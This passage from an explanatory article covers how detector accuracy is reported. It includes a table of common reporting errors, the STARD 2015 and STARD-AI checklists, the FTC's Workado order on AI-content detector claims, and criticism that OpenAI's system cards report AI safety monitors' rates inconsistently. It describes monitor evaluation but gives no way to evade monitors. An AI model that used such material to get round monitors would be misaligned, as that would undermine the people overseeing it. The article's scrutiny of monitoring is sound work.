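| False-alarm rate confused with the share of alarms that are false | "False positives" as a percentage of something unnamed | The denominator |
| Positive class reversed | Recall or precision with no statement of what counts as a positive | The definition of a positive, and both rows of the table |
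| Undecided cases left out | The totals fall short of the number of cases collected | The number left out of each class, and the rates with them counted each way |
| Detectors compared at different false-alarm rates | A claim to catch more, with no F beside it | Hit rates at the same F |
| AUC without an operating point | A single area and no threshold | H at a false-alarm rate suited to the use, and how the evaluators set the threshold |

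### Reporting standards

Medical researchers have a checklist for this purpose. STARD 2015, the current version of the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, has 30 items for studies that compare a test's results with the best available diagnosis. Several items correspond to the errors above. Researchers should report the table of test results against diagnoses, give confidence intervals, and explain how they handled missing and indeterminate results. They should define the threshold and state whether they fixed it in advance. They should also describe how they recruited the patients, how severe the disease was in those who had it, and what other conditions the rest had. These patient details correspond to a description of the positives and negatives in a detector study.

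STARD-AI, published in 2025, adds or changes 18 items for diagnostic systems that use AI. Under these items, authors report more about the datasets, the AI system and its evaluation, and about whether it works equally well for different groups of patients. Authors can follow both checklists and still test on unsuitable cases. But if Workado had followed them on its page, it would have had to disclose that the 98% figure came from research abstracts.

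AI monitors don't seem to have an equivalent that developers generally follow. In the two cards, published about two months apart, OpenAI reports recall and precision for one monitor and recall alone for another. It gives rates for the cybersecurity monitor in February but not in April, so a reader can't tell whether that monitor improved.

The closest thing to a binding rule is the Workado order, which the FTC approved 3–0. It bars the company from making claims about how well its AI-content detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the evidence must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, and Workado must post a description of it within a day of making a claim. The order applies to one company and to detectors of AI-made text, images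 and video, so it doesn't cover monitors of agents. The FTC's summary also doesn't mention any requirement that Workado publish a false-alarm rate.
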